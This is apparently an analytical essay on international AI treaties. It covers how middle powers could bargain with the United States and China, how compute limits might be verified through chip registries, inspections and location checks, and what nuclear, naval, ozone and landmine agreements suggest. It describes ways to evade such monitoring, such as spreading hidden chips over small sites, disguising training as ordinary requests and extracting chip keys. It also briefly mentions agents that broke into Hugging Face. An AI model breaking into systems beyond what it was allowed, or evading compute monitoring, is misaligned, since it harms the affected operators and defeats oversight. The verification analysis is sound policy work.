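|---|---|---|---|
| A rival model that has passed the tests | $34 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| Open-weight models | $24 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $24 billion |

If one company refuses and its competitors comply, the coalition loses less than the company does. If all the American companies refuse, perhaps because the US government asks them to, the coalition has to fall back on open-weight models, which trail by only about four months but often come from China. The coalition's institutes could download and test these models without anyone's permission. But if the models failed the tests, the coalition would have to either waive its own rules or accept the $24 billion loss.

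The companies may be more exposed than these profits suggest. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute calls companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "definitely vulnerable" to cheaper competitors as they seek money from public investors. A company about to sell shares would not want to announce that it had lost 30% of its customers.

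### Retaliation

The calculation leaves out any response by the American government. The EU sells the United States more than $500 billion of goods a year, so a new 5% tariff on them would cost at least $25 billion a year, more than the coalition's worst loss in the example. European exporters and their American customers would share that cost, but a trade dispute could easily cost more than the original one.

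Washington could also make threats unrelated to trade. Leicht mentions intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and says no clever AI policy would protect Europe against such threats. The treaty would have all members act together in response, but the United States can still bargain with them one at a time. It might exempt Japan from tariffs and threaten Germany with the loss of American troops. Members could promise to compensate whoever suffers most, which could cover lost exports but not lost military protection.

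Joint development would provoke Washington too. Leicht's *The Moonshot* complains that nobody who wants a sovereign frontier model has worked out how to protect it from American coercion and a domestic backlash at the same time. The three strategies would give Washington different grounds for retaliation. A testing rule that applied equally to European, Chinese and American models would be harder to portray as an attack on the United States than an embargo would be, and a coalition could start with requirements that the companies have already accepted at home.

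### Free-riding and defection

A country that stays out of the treaty would benefit from a halt to superintelligence as much as any member, without sharing the cost of the sanctions. Members have a similar incentive to leave. Leicht argues that defecting from the treaty brings large rewards and that members have no way to back down gradually. If Washington offered India cheap chips and a trade deal, India might do better by accepting. A coalition of the EU and India would then shrink to about 5% of the world's population.

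The treaty's designers reply that trade restrictions make staying out costly, and they have suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Ultimately, they rely on leaders believing that even a successful American superintelligence would end their countries' independence, which would make those leaders hard to buy off. But most of the governments the treaty needs would have to believe this before they signed.

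MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, provided that its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. A coalition with the United States would come much closer to meeting that condition than one without it. Middle powers hold some chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but AI Scenarios predicts that the superpowers will replace these chokepoints within a few years.

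The other two strategies suffer less from free-riding. If a coalition publishes its test results, outsiders can use them at no extra cost to the coalition. A joint project can reserve its models for the countries that paid for them, unless it publishes the weights.

### Dependence on American technology

Middle powers would be threatening or competing with companies whose products they use every day. Most rely almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing, according to Chatham House. If the US government ordered those providers to withdraw, hospitals and ministries would lose the cloud services they run on as well as their AI tools. A coalition could reduce the danger by moving its most important services to its own data centres before making any threat, but that would take years and require money that no member has set aside.

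Joint development is the option that depends most on American cooperation. The project would need American chips, and Leicht adds that it would also need American coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, because frontier laboratories already rely heavily on them. Researchers who moved from California to Europe would work much more slowly without them. He suggests negotiating temporary access and using it to build a replacement first. Nvidia would probably welcome another large customer, but the American government would have to approve the exports, and Leicht thinks it is very unlikely to help a European project build a model it considers too dangerous to sell freely.

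### Falling behind while abstaining

Members of the treaty would give up frontier AI while the United States and China kept developing it. How much this would hurt them depends on how long a useful capability stays exclusive. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, argues that most countries do not need a frontier model of their own, because open-source models keep catching up within months and are good enough for their purposes. Leicht argues that if American researchers discover a material a few months before Europeans do, and a factory takes two years to produce it, the delay hardly matters.

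He thinks this would change as AI and automated factories sped up development, because a country that always improved its product a few months earlier could build up a large advantage. Abecassis and colleagues also doubt that the best open models will stay open, because governments will press developers not to publish models that can help someone build a weapon. Countries that had relied on catching up would then fall further behind each year.

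The treaty's supporters still consider falling behind the smaller loss. If the race ends as *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts, a middle power that kept up for a few more years would lose its independence anyway. This argument is much weaker if AI levels off below superintelligence, because members would then have given up years of growth to prevent something that was not going to happen. Open models could limit that loss, but only if the treaty let members use them. The treaty restricts imports of AI services from non-members, and its designers would have to decide whether that restriction covers a Chinese model that anyone can download.

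## Whether a deal can be checked, and whether more members help

A government that accepts a limit on AI needs to know how many chips its rival has, what it uses them for and what its researchers are working on. The number of chips is the easiest to check, because chips are expensive and only a few factories make them. Research is the hardest, because a forbidden project may involve only a few people with a new idea. The number of countries that have to help with the checking depends on where the chips and researchers are.

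### What the two designs would check

Scher and colleagues set their limits in FLOP, the number of calculations used to train a model. Their draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans runs above 10²⁴. The ban would cover a run the size of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size would need two to five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on how efficiently it ran.

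Plan A limits the ability of models instead, so its inspectors would have to test models as well as count chips.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²² | A ceiling on ability that rises over time |
| Existing chips | Every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents goes to a monitored site | The two governments locate an estimated 98.5% and move them to sites that both can audit |
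| New chips | Members track them from the factory | Auditors in the factories check that they go to the audited sites |
| Research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Developers publish their methods |

Both designs track chips rather than buildings, for reasons given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). There are hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centres, some of which run a government's classified networks, and more than 80% of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI. Inspectors who entered every site would find no AI chips at most of them and would cause a political row at the classified ones.

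### Which tools exist

Inspectors could start with a registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. This looks manageable for new chips because a few companies dominate their design and production. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing power that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

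The records of chips already sold are much poorer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves out the smaller makers, and most of its estimates have a range of about a factor of two. Such figures couldn't show that 1.5% of the world's chips had disappeared. Inspectors would need the makers' own sales records, and would then have to trace every resale.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
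| Sales, customs and electricity records | Where chips went, and large sites that nobody declared | Available, if governments share them |
| Satellites and spying | Large data centres and secret projects | In use, but weak on small sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Banned research and hidden chips | Possible now, but informants need legal protection |
| Inspectors at data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now, with the host's consent |
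| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where a chip is | Early stage |
| Monitoring that separates training from everyday use | What the chips are doing | One to two years away, according to *Introducing Plan A* |

A chip can show roughly where it is by signing a message with a secret key and replying too quickly to be far away. But if someone extracts the key, another computer can answer in the chip's place. Scher and colleagues add that an owner could decline to install the necessary software, so they want inspectors next to the chips at first.

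Finding out what the chips are doing is harder than finding them. One approach is to limit how fast racks of chips can exchange data, because training a large model across many racks normally requires them to exchange huge amounts, while answering users' questions requires little. If inspectors removed the fast links between racks and limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, sending one full update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day. This would slow training a great deal but not prevent it, because developers have methods that send smaller and less frequent updates.

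Inspectors could also pick some of the work at random and have a separate computer repeat it. If they repeated one task in a thousand, a cheat who disguised 5,000 training tasks as ordinary requests would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected. This assumes repeating a disguised task always exposes it, which nobody has yet shown for clever disguises.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, proposes a system of this general kind that engineers could fit to existing data centres and that would not require chips both countries trust. Both would still have to trust the chip tracking, because inspectors can't monitor a data centre they don't know about. The draft leaves the tracking problem aside as more political than technical.

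The same project's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that the rules Washington and Beijing can propose will depend largely on what they can verify. If so, work on verification tools should come before negotiations about limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Engineers from both countries could test a monitoring system on a few hundred old chips without either government promising any restrictions.

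### What the hidden chips could do

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander gives 98.5% as the share of chips accounted for, which leaves 1.5% hidden. Whether that is a small amount depends on how many chips exist worldwide.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Voronoi's figures imply sales of about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, makers would have sold roughly another 22 million by the end of September 2026, for a total of 42 million. The hidden 1.5% would then equal 630,000 H100s.

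An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If training uses 40% of that, one chip contributes about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and 630,000 chips contribute about 8 × 10²⁷. The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden chips could therefore repeat that run about once every 23 days.

| Hidden chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Runs the size of Grok 4's |
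|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the world's, end of 2025 | 300,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 8 |
| 1.5% of the world's, September 2026 | 630,000 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 16 |
| 1.5% of those in the United States, September 2026 | 450,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 11 |
| 1.5% of those in China, September 2026 | 63,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 |

(The two national rows use the customs-based shares of 72% and 10%. In their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume that chips run about 2.5 times as fast, which would raise every result by that factor.)

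Alexander applies the 98.5% figure both to the world's chips and to China's alone, and the results differ tenfold. The result for China matters most to an American president. If both countries were held to the same percentage, the United States could hide seven times as many chips as China, so Chinese negotiators would do better to ask for a limit on the number of missing chips than on the percentage.

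Even 98.5% may be optimistic for China. Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the country's compute, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). American officials could hardly find those chips, so the Chinese owners would have to declare hardware they had bought illegally. Few would do so without an amnesty.

This is consistent with the Plan A team's estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. A secret copy of Grok 4 would gain China little when better models are legally on sale. To overtake everyone else, a covert project would have to do years of experiments as well as final training runs, with a small fraction of the computing power that open projects had. In one branch of the scenario, the secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide.

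The result is far more worrying for the MIRI draft. Even the smallest hidden stock of chips in the table could do nearly 800 times the banned amount of training in a year. Scher and colleagues accept that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. Their design therefore needs its ban on research, which would deny a secret project the new methods that make each chip more useful.

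Hiding 630,000 chips in one place would be very difficult because of the power they would need. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, at 1.1 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. But 63,000 chips would need only about 100 megawatts, and a government could divide them among twenty sites of 5 megawatts each. These would look like ordinary data centres from above, so investigators would need sales records or an informant to find them.

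This makes it risky to save effort by inspecting only the biggest sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only those sites, to protect trade secrets and because governments tend to resist on-site inspection. That is sensible for a first trial, but under a treaty that limited training, a cheat would know how small to keep its sites to avoid inspection.

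### Why two might be enough

The United States and China could do much of the checking without other countries. About 82% of AI compute has ended up in these two countries since 2022, their companies design nearly all AI chips, and each government already spies on the other.

Combining imperfect methods also improves the chance of detection. In the payoff table at the start, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the other side has more than a one-in-three chance of noticing in time. Two independent methods with a 20% chance each would together have a 36% chance. In practice they may fail together, since a government that can silence its engineers can probably falsify its electricity records too.

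The required chance of detection also rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 100 points instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed 98%. No combination of satellites and spies can guarantee that, so governments that expect superintelligence to bring total victory would find almost any verification inadequate.

Detection has to come early as well. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a breach of Plan A could set off much faster AI progress than there would have been without the deal. To deal with this, the plan would let each side stop the other's chips. For example, American chips in Mongolia would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. Beijing could then respond quickly to any breach it noticed, but withholding the messages would not stop hidden chips, which could run without them.

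### Why two might not be enough

About 18% of AI compute is in other countries. On the estimate above, that is 7.6 million H100-equivalents, twelve times the hidden 1.5%. American companies probably own much of it, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not match owners to locations. Washington can order an American company to declare its chips in Malaysia, but only Malaysia can let Chinese inspectors into the building.

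Renting computing power abroad causes a similar problem. A Chinese developer could train a forbidden model in a Brazilian data centre without moving any chips. The evidence would be in the provider's records, and Brazilian law would determine who could see them. Smuggled chips often pass through third countries too, so customs officers there may have the only record of where a shipment went.

The two superpowers could get some of this help through pressure. A data-centre owner who wants the next shipment of chips will probably let inspectors in. That works for sites the inspectors already know about, but finding the others would require help from local police, customs offices and electricity companies, which is harder to compel.

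A limit on chips therefore needs cooperation from the governments of places that make, trade or host them in large numbers. The number of such governments is probably closer to twenty than to 193, the UN's full membership. They need not have an equal vote on everything, but each can ask for something in return for sharing its records.

Checking a ban on research would require more countries to take part. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough to make interviews practical. Many of them live outside the United States and China, and only their own governments can lawfully question them. If a leading researcher moved to a country outside the agreement, inspectors would have no right to ask about her work.

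Whistleblowers also need someone they can report to. An engineer at a secret Chinese laboratory who told the American embassy about it would be committing espionage. She might be a little more willing to tell an international office that her own government had agreed to, especially if a third country offered her asylum. The UN brief lists whistleblower protection among its measures, but formal protection means little to someone whose family the police can still reach.

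### Neutral inspectors and leaked secrets

Suppose American intelligence reports a secret training site in Inner Mongolia, and China replies that it is an ordinary data centre. Each country's inspectors would have a motive to support their own government's account. Under the MIRI draft, a state with credible evidence may sabotage or even bomb a dangerous project, so other governments would want the site checked by someone with less at stake. More governments would believe a report from a third country's inspector, even though that inspector might detect no more than an American one.

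But each additional inspector could also leak what they see. If each national team had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 4% with two teams and 18% with ten.

The kind of information that leaks matters as much as how often leaks happen. A model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits each, would take 250 years to pass through a connection that carried 1,000 bits per second. A ten-page description of how the developer trained it would take about four minutes, and an inspector could just remember the main idea. Engineers can therefore protect the models fairly well, but not the methods behind them. Plan A avoids part of the problem by having developers publish their methods, but American companies would regard that as giving away what the inspections were supposed to protect.

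The arithmetic also treats all leaks as equally harmful. Washington most fears a leak to China, and under a two-party deal Chinese inspectors would already be inside American data centres. Neutral inspectors would reduce that danger if they replaced the rival's inspectors and told each government only whether a site had passed, but would increase it if they worked alongside the rival's inspectors. The MIRI draft would provide little of this benefit, because its technical body must share everything it learns with both superpowers.

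Neutral inspectors would be hard to find. Both governments would suspect an inspector from a country that shares intelligence with the other, and many qualified engineers depend on American or Chinese companies for their careers. Each government would probably also insist on sending its own experts if it suspected serious cheating. A workable compromise would be to let American and Chinese engineers examine the monitoring equipment before it is installed, then have a small third-country team operate it and report the result. The two governments would send in their own experts only after a failed test.

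### What cheaper training would change

Under the assumptions above, 40,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in a year. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling by two thirds a year, far smaller clusters could soon train an equally capable model.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed for one year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | A large commercial data centre |
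| 3 | 1,500 | Fewer than DeepSeek used to train V3 |
| 5 | 160 | A medium-sized company's cluster |
| 7 | 18 | A well-funded university laboratory |

Newer models have already overtaken Grok 4, so nobody would write a treaty to stop a copy of it. A more dangerous level that needed 100 times as much computing would reach the last row about four years later. Either way, the places worth inspecting would grow from dozens to many thousands, in nearly every country. Two governments and twenty partners could watch the large data centres but not every university.

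Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. If a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips made a similar discovery and kept it secret, it would be as effective as a project with 11% of them. A second such discovery would raise the equivalent share to 78%.

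Supporters of Plan A think this is unlikely. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements that work with much less computing than frontier systems use have been rare. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, estimates that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing. If that is right, a project with few chips would also make few discoveries.

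One critic in the same discussion thinks a very efficient method will probably appear anyway, and wants to restrict publication and keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone replied that if both governments then learned of such a method, each could use it without the other knowing. At that point, neither better inspection of data centres nor more members would help. The deal would depend on each government fearing the technology enough to hold back even while suspecting that its rival had not.

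Alexander similarly thinks that deals that don't rely on trust become impossible once a dangerous model can be trained on university hardware, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines. Plan A is meant to be finished before then. A treaty intended to last for decades, like MIRI's, would need nearly every government to police its own laboratories well before that point, so there is more reason to recruit them early than under Plan A. The treaty could require any country with more than a certain number of chips to join, and lower that number each year as training required fewer chips.

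## What earlier agreements show about starting with two or with many

Diplomats have had to choose before between starting with two countries and starting with many, in agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, landmines and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For each agreement, readers can check who wrote the text, who joined later and how well it worked. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, is the precedent for a US-led group of allies. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, but some claims made for each design fit them badly.

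### A worldwide plan that failed and an agency that lasted

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the bombs go first and the controls follow.

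The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. The commission had only twelve members, so it is hard to blame the failure on its size. The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk, and they would have disagreed just as much in bilateral talks.

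President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953 as a way to share peaceful nuclear technology. The United States drafted its statute with seven friendly governments, then brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. Eighty-one countries approved the text unanimously in October 1956, and the agency opened the next year. At first it inspected mainly the projects it had helped with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made inspections compulsory for most countries. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. In 1997, forty years after it opened, the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including short-notice visits to suspect sites.

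### Agreements that stayed between two

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive and decode. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each government responsible for the line on its own territory, including keeping it working continuously and delivering messages promptly to its leader. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials wanted to reserve the line for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation. The agreement needed no inspectors, because either side could test the line by sending a message.

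The American and Soviet governments used the hotline in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Washington explained that American aircraft near the fighting were going to help a ship that Israeli forces had attacked. They agreed to modernise the line in 1971, 1984 and 1988. Kennedy (1963) had called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider measures would follow. Less than seven weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, which more than a hundred other states later joined. But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and it is more likely that the fright over the Cuban missile crisis led to both agreements than that the hotline led to the test ban.

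The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required more, because it governed how captains and pilots behaved. Ships had to stay clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. American and Soviet ships had been bumping each other for years when the United States proposed talks in March 1968. That May, a Soviet bomber crashed while flying close to an American aircraft carrier. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, but the negotiators then needed only two rounds.

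Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, cites a fall in incidents between the American and Soviet navies from 100 a year to 40 within two years of their agreement. Relations were improving anyway, so the agreement may not explain the whole fall. It faced a harder test during the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. The two navies also met every year to discuss violations. In 1980, when relations were much worse, the Americans declined the lavish social programme but still held the meeting, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2022).

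Other countries eventually got similar protection by signing their own agreements, but they never merged these into a common treaty. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such agreements, including the United States. Britain was the second to sign, in 1986, fourteen years after the original agreement, and Turkey signed only in 2004, with Russia.

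Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposed a similar naval agreement with China. Much of the harassment of American ships came from Chinese law-enforcement vessels, cargo ships and fishing boats, which an agreement between navies would not cover. Similarly, an AI agreement that bound only governments would not cover companies, such as the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each government would have to apply the rules to its developers by law.

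Washington and Beijing did sign a looser agreement in January 1998 to consult about safety at sea. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, China held the American crew for eleven days, and the two governments did not hold the special meeting under the agreement until September. Like the 1998 agreement, the incident channel they promised in 2026 lacks agreed rules of conduct, so the agreement is a less encouraging precedent for it than the hotline.

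### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons began with Ireland, which had no nuclear industry. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, withdrew a draft UN resolution that faced too much opposition and asked instead for a vote on one paragraph warning that more nuclear powers would endanger peace. The paragraph passed with 37 votes in favor, none against and 44 abstentions, according to Mervyn O'Driscoll's *The Aiken Factor* (Wilson Center). In *The prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, Boland (1959) then asked the General Assembly on Ireland's behalf to consider an international agreement. By the end of 1961 the Assembly had adopted three Irish resolutions, the last without objection.

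Little happened for several years. The United States was considering a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several NATO countries, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made both countries more anxious for a treaty, and the United States gradually dropped the plan for the fleet.

In July 1966 the State Department told Adrian Fisher, an American negotiator in Geneva, to show his Soviet counterpart a possible text "on a personal basis", so it would commit neither government. The text banned giving nuclear weapons to a state that had none, but omitted the disputed words about giving them to a group of states. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, reports that the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, noticed the omission but still called the text a step towards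 his government's position. Confidential talks followed in New York that autumn. Wording like this would have been difficult to try out in front of a full committee.

On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which they chaired together. The drafts had eight articles, and the one on inspections was blank. By January 1968 the text had eleven articles. Britain's delegate, Fred Mulley, went through the changes one by one in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968). The last column below also draws on declassified American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

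| Subject | August 1967 | January 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Blank | The IAEA checks peaceful nuclear material in states without the bomb | The United States, with its European allies, against Soviet objections |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | The treaty would not restrict it | A duty to help other members develop it | Mexico |
| Disarmament | Preamble only | A duty to negotiate | Mexico and other non-aligned states |
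| Nuclear-free zones | Preamble only | An article of their own | Mexico |
| Amendments | Could bind a member that disagreed | Each member may refuse them | Romania, among others |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a conference decides | Italy and West Germany |

The General Assembly endorsed a slightly revised text on 12 June 1968 with 95 votes in favour, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

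Some of what the non-nuclear states obtained was worth little. The January 1968 draft also promised them a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, but such explosions proved impractical. The duty to negotiate disarmament has no deadline. Mulley himself warned that the treaty would not last without some progress on disarmament, and in May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without agreement. Members still dispute that duty, although a quarrel over Iran caused the final breakdown, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). But the right to refuse amendments did protect the non-nuclear states, and MIRI's draft AI treaty gives ordinary members no comparable right.

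The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties. In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. By the National Security Archive's count, five more countries have built them since 1968, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Historians disagree about how much of this restraint the treaty produced. The political scientist Etel Solingen credits it with some successes but thinks leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more.

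Superpower pressure did not bring the countries that most wanted the bomb into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada warned Indira Gandhi that its parliament might review aid and nuclear cooperation if India stayed out, but India stayed out because of China and Pakistan. Pakistan refused because India had refused. France and China, which already had the bomb, joined only in 1992. Scher and colleagues expect a US-China coalition on AI to attract nearly all other states. Nearly all states did join the nuclear treaty, but the exceptions included India, Pakistan and Israel, which all built nuclear weapons.

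### The ozone treaty and its trade rules

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Industrial countries dominated the negotiations, and twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. It required signatories to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. It could take effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

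Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A country that wanted to sell refrigerators abroad therefore had a reason to join. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out and asked for help with the cost of substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to phase CFCs out completely and created a fund of $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

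Every UN member now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

The Montreal Protocol also partly answers the argument that only a tiny governing council could update training limits often enough. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change then binds every member without new ratification. Members did this six times between 1990 and 2007. This process is too slow for an emergency but fast enough for a yearly review of a computing limit, provided the United States and China would accept being outvoted.

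Other features of the Montreal Protocol would be hard to reproduce for AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a developer told not to train a stronger model has no equivalent product to sell. Cheating on CFCs could also be detected by sampling the air, which is not possible for secret training runs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan were used to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The United States and the European Community, the largest producers, were also members from the start, whereas a middle-power AI treaty would aim its trade restrictions at the two leading AI powers.

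### A ban without the great powers

In 1996, negotiations under a UN convention on conventional weapons failed to ban antipersonnel landmines, partly because decisions required consensus. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the early drafts, campaigners took part in the talks, and the final conference in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea. The conference refused, and the United States was not among the 122 countries that signed the treaty in December 1997.

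Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to fewer than ten in 2013, but by 2025 they had risen to 19 a day, or 6,929 in the year. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to new mines in Myanmar and to refugees returning to mined land in Syria. Neither country belongs to the treaty, so the figures are better evidence of how far the treaty reaches than of whether its members obey it.

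The mine ban has held up less well where members feel threatened by a country outside the treaty. It had 166 parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), before Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lebanon has joined, so there are now 162. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to make a million from 2028. Ukraine is still a member but has been making and using mines during the war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined.

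A coalition that gave up frontier AI while the United States and China continued would put its members in a position like Finland's, but with less in return. A country that stops laying mines makes its own fields safer whatever Russia does, but the coalition's members would still be exposed to a dangerous model built elsewhere.

| Agreement | Who drafted it | Members now | What changed as it grew | Result |
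|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States | None | Never adopted | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| IAEA, 1957 | Eight states, then twelve | About 180 | Inspections became wider and stricter | Regular inspections, but missed Iraq's programme |
| Hotline, 1963 | Two governments | 2 | Only the equipment | Used in crises since 1967 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Two governments, then a committee | 191 | Disarmament and energy duties, before signing | Five new nuclear states since 1968, fewer than feared |
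| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Two navies | 2, plus eleven separate NATO versions | Nothing; others signed their own | Incidents down from 100 to 40 a year |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mainly industrial countries | 197 states and the EU | Full phase-out and a fund | About 99% less production |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Middle powers and campaigners | 162 | Little; five members later left | Fewer casualties until 2013, then more |

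### What difference the order made

Having two powers draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty sped it up because they were the ones who disagreed. Ireland had the support of the whole General Assembly in 1961 but still had to wait for a treaty. Once confidential US-Soviet talks began in September 1966, a joint draft took eleven months and UN approval less than ten more. Roshchin thought that settling inspections with the Americans first would make the treaty easier to defend in the General Assembly, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. Even Aiken left the details to the nuclear powers and thought that once they had a basic agreement, others should sign without delaying over finer points.

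The landmine ban took even less time, though many more countries negotiated it and neither superpower led. Its supporters could go ahead without any particular state, whereas an AI agreement that limits frontier training would need both the United States and China. Those two would probably have to reach a private deal at some point, whatever the forum, but they could do so within a wider negotiation. The American and Soviet delegates who signed the hotline agreement both sat on the eighteen-nation committee, which gave other states a chance to change the non-proliferation draft within months.

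Agreements between two powers did not automatically expand to include others. The US-Soviet hotline and naval rules protected the two countries from each other and did not need anyone else to take part. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed other countries to join because it was meant to restrain them. On this evidence, a US-China arrangement for reporting AI accidents could stay bilateral for decades, while a limit on AI training would have to offer other governments something in return as soon as their developers or data centres mattered.

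Those governments' bargaining power depended on what they could withhold. Mexico won new articles while the superpowers still wanted votes at the UN. China and India won funding three years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, because their growing use of CFCs could have undone other countries' cuts. Latecomers can therefore sometimes reopen a finished text, if their refusal to join would hurt the countries that already support it. That would be harder for countries with few chips and no frontier developers.

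None of these agreements made the two leading powers halt their own programmes, as MIRI's draft and Plan A would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no limits on American or Soviet arsenals. The two governments began to limit their missiles in 1972, through separate treaties that set high limits and relied on satellites to check compliance. They first agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile bases in 1987.

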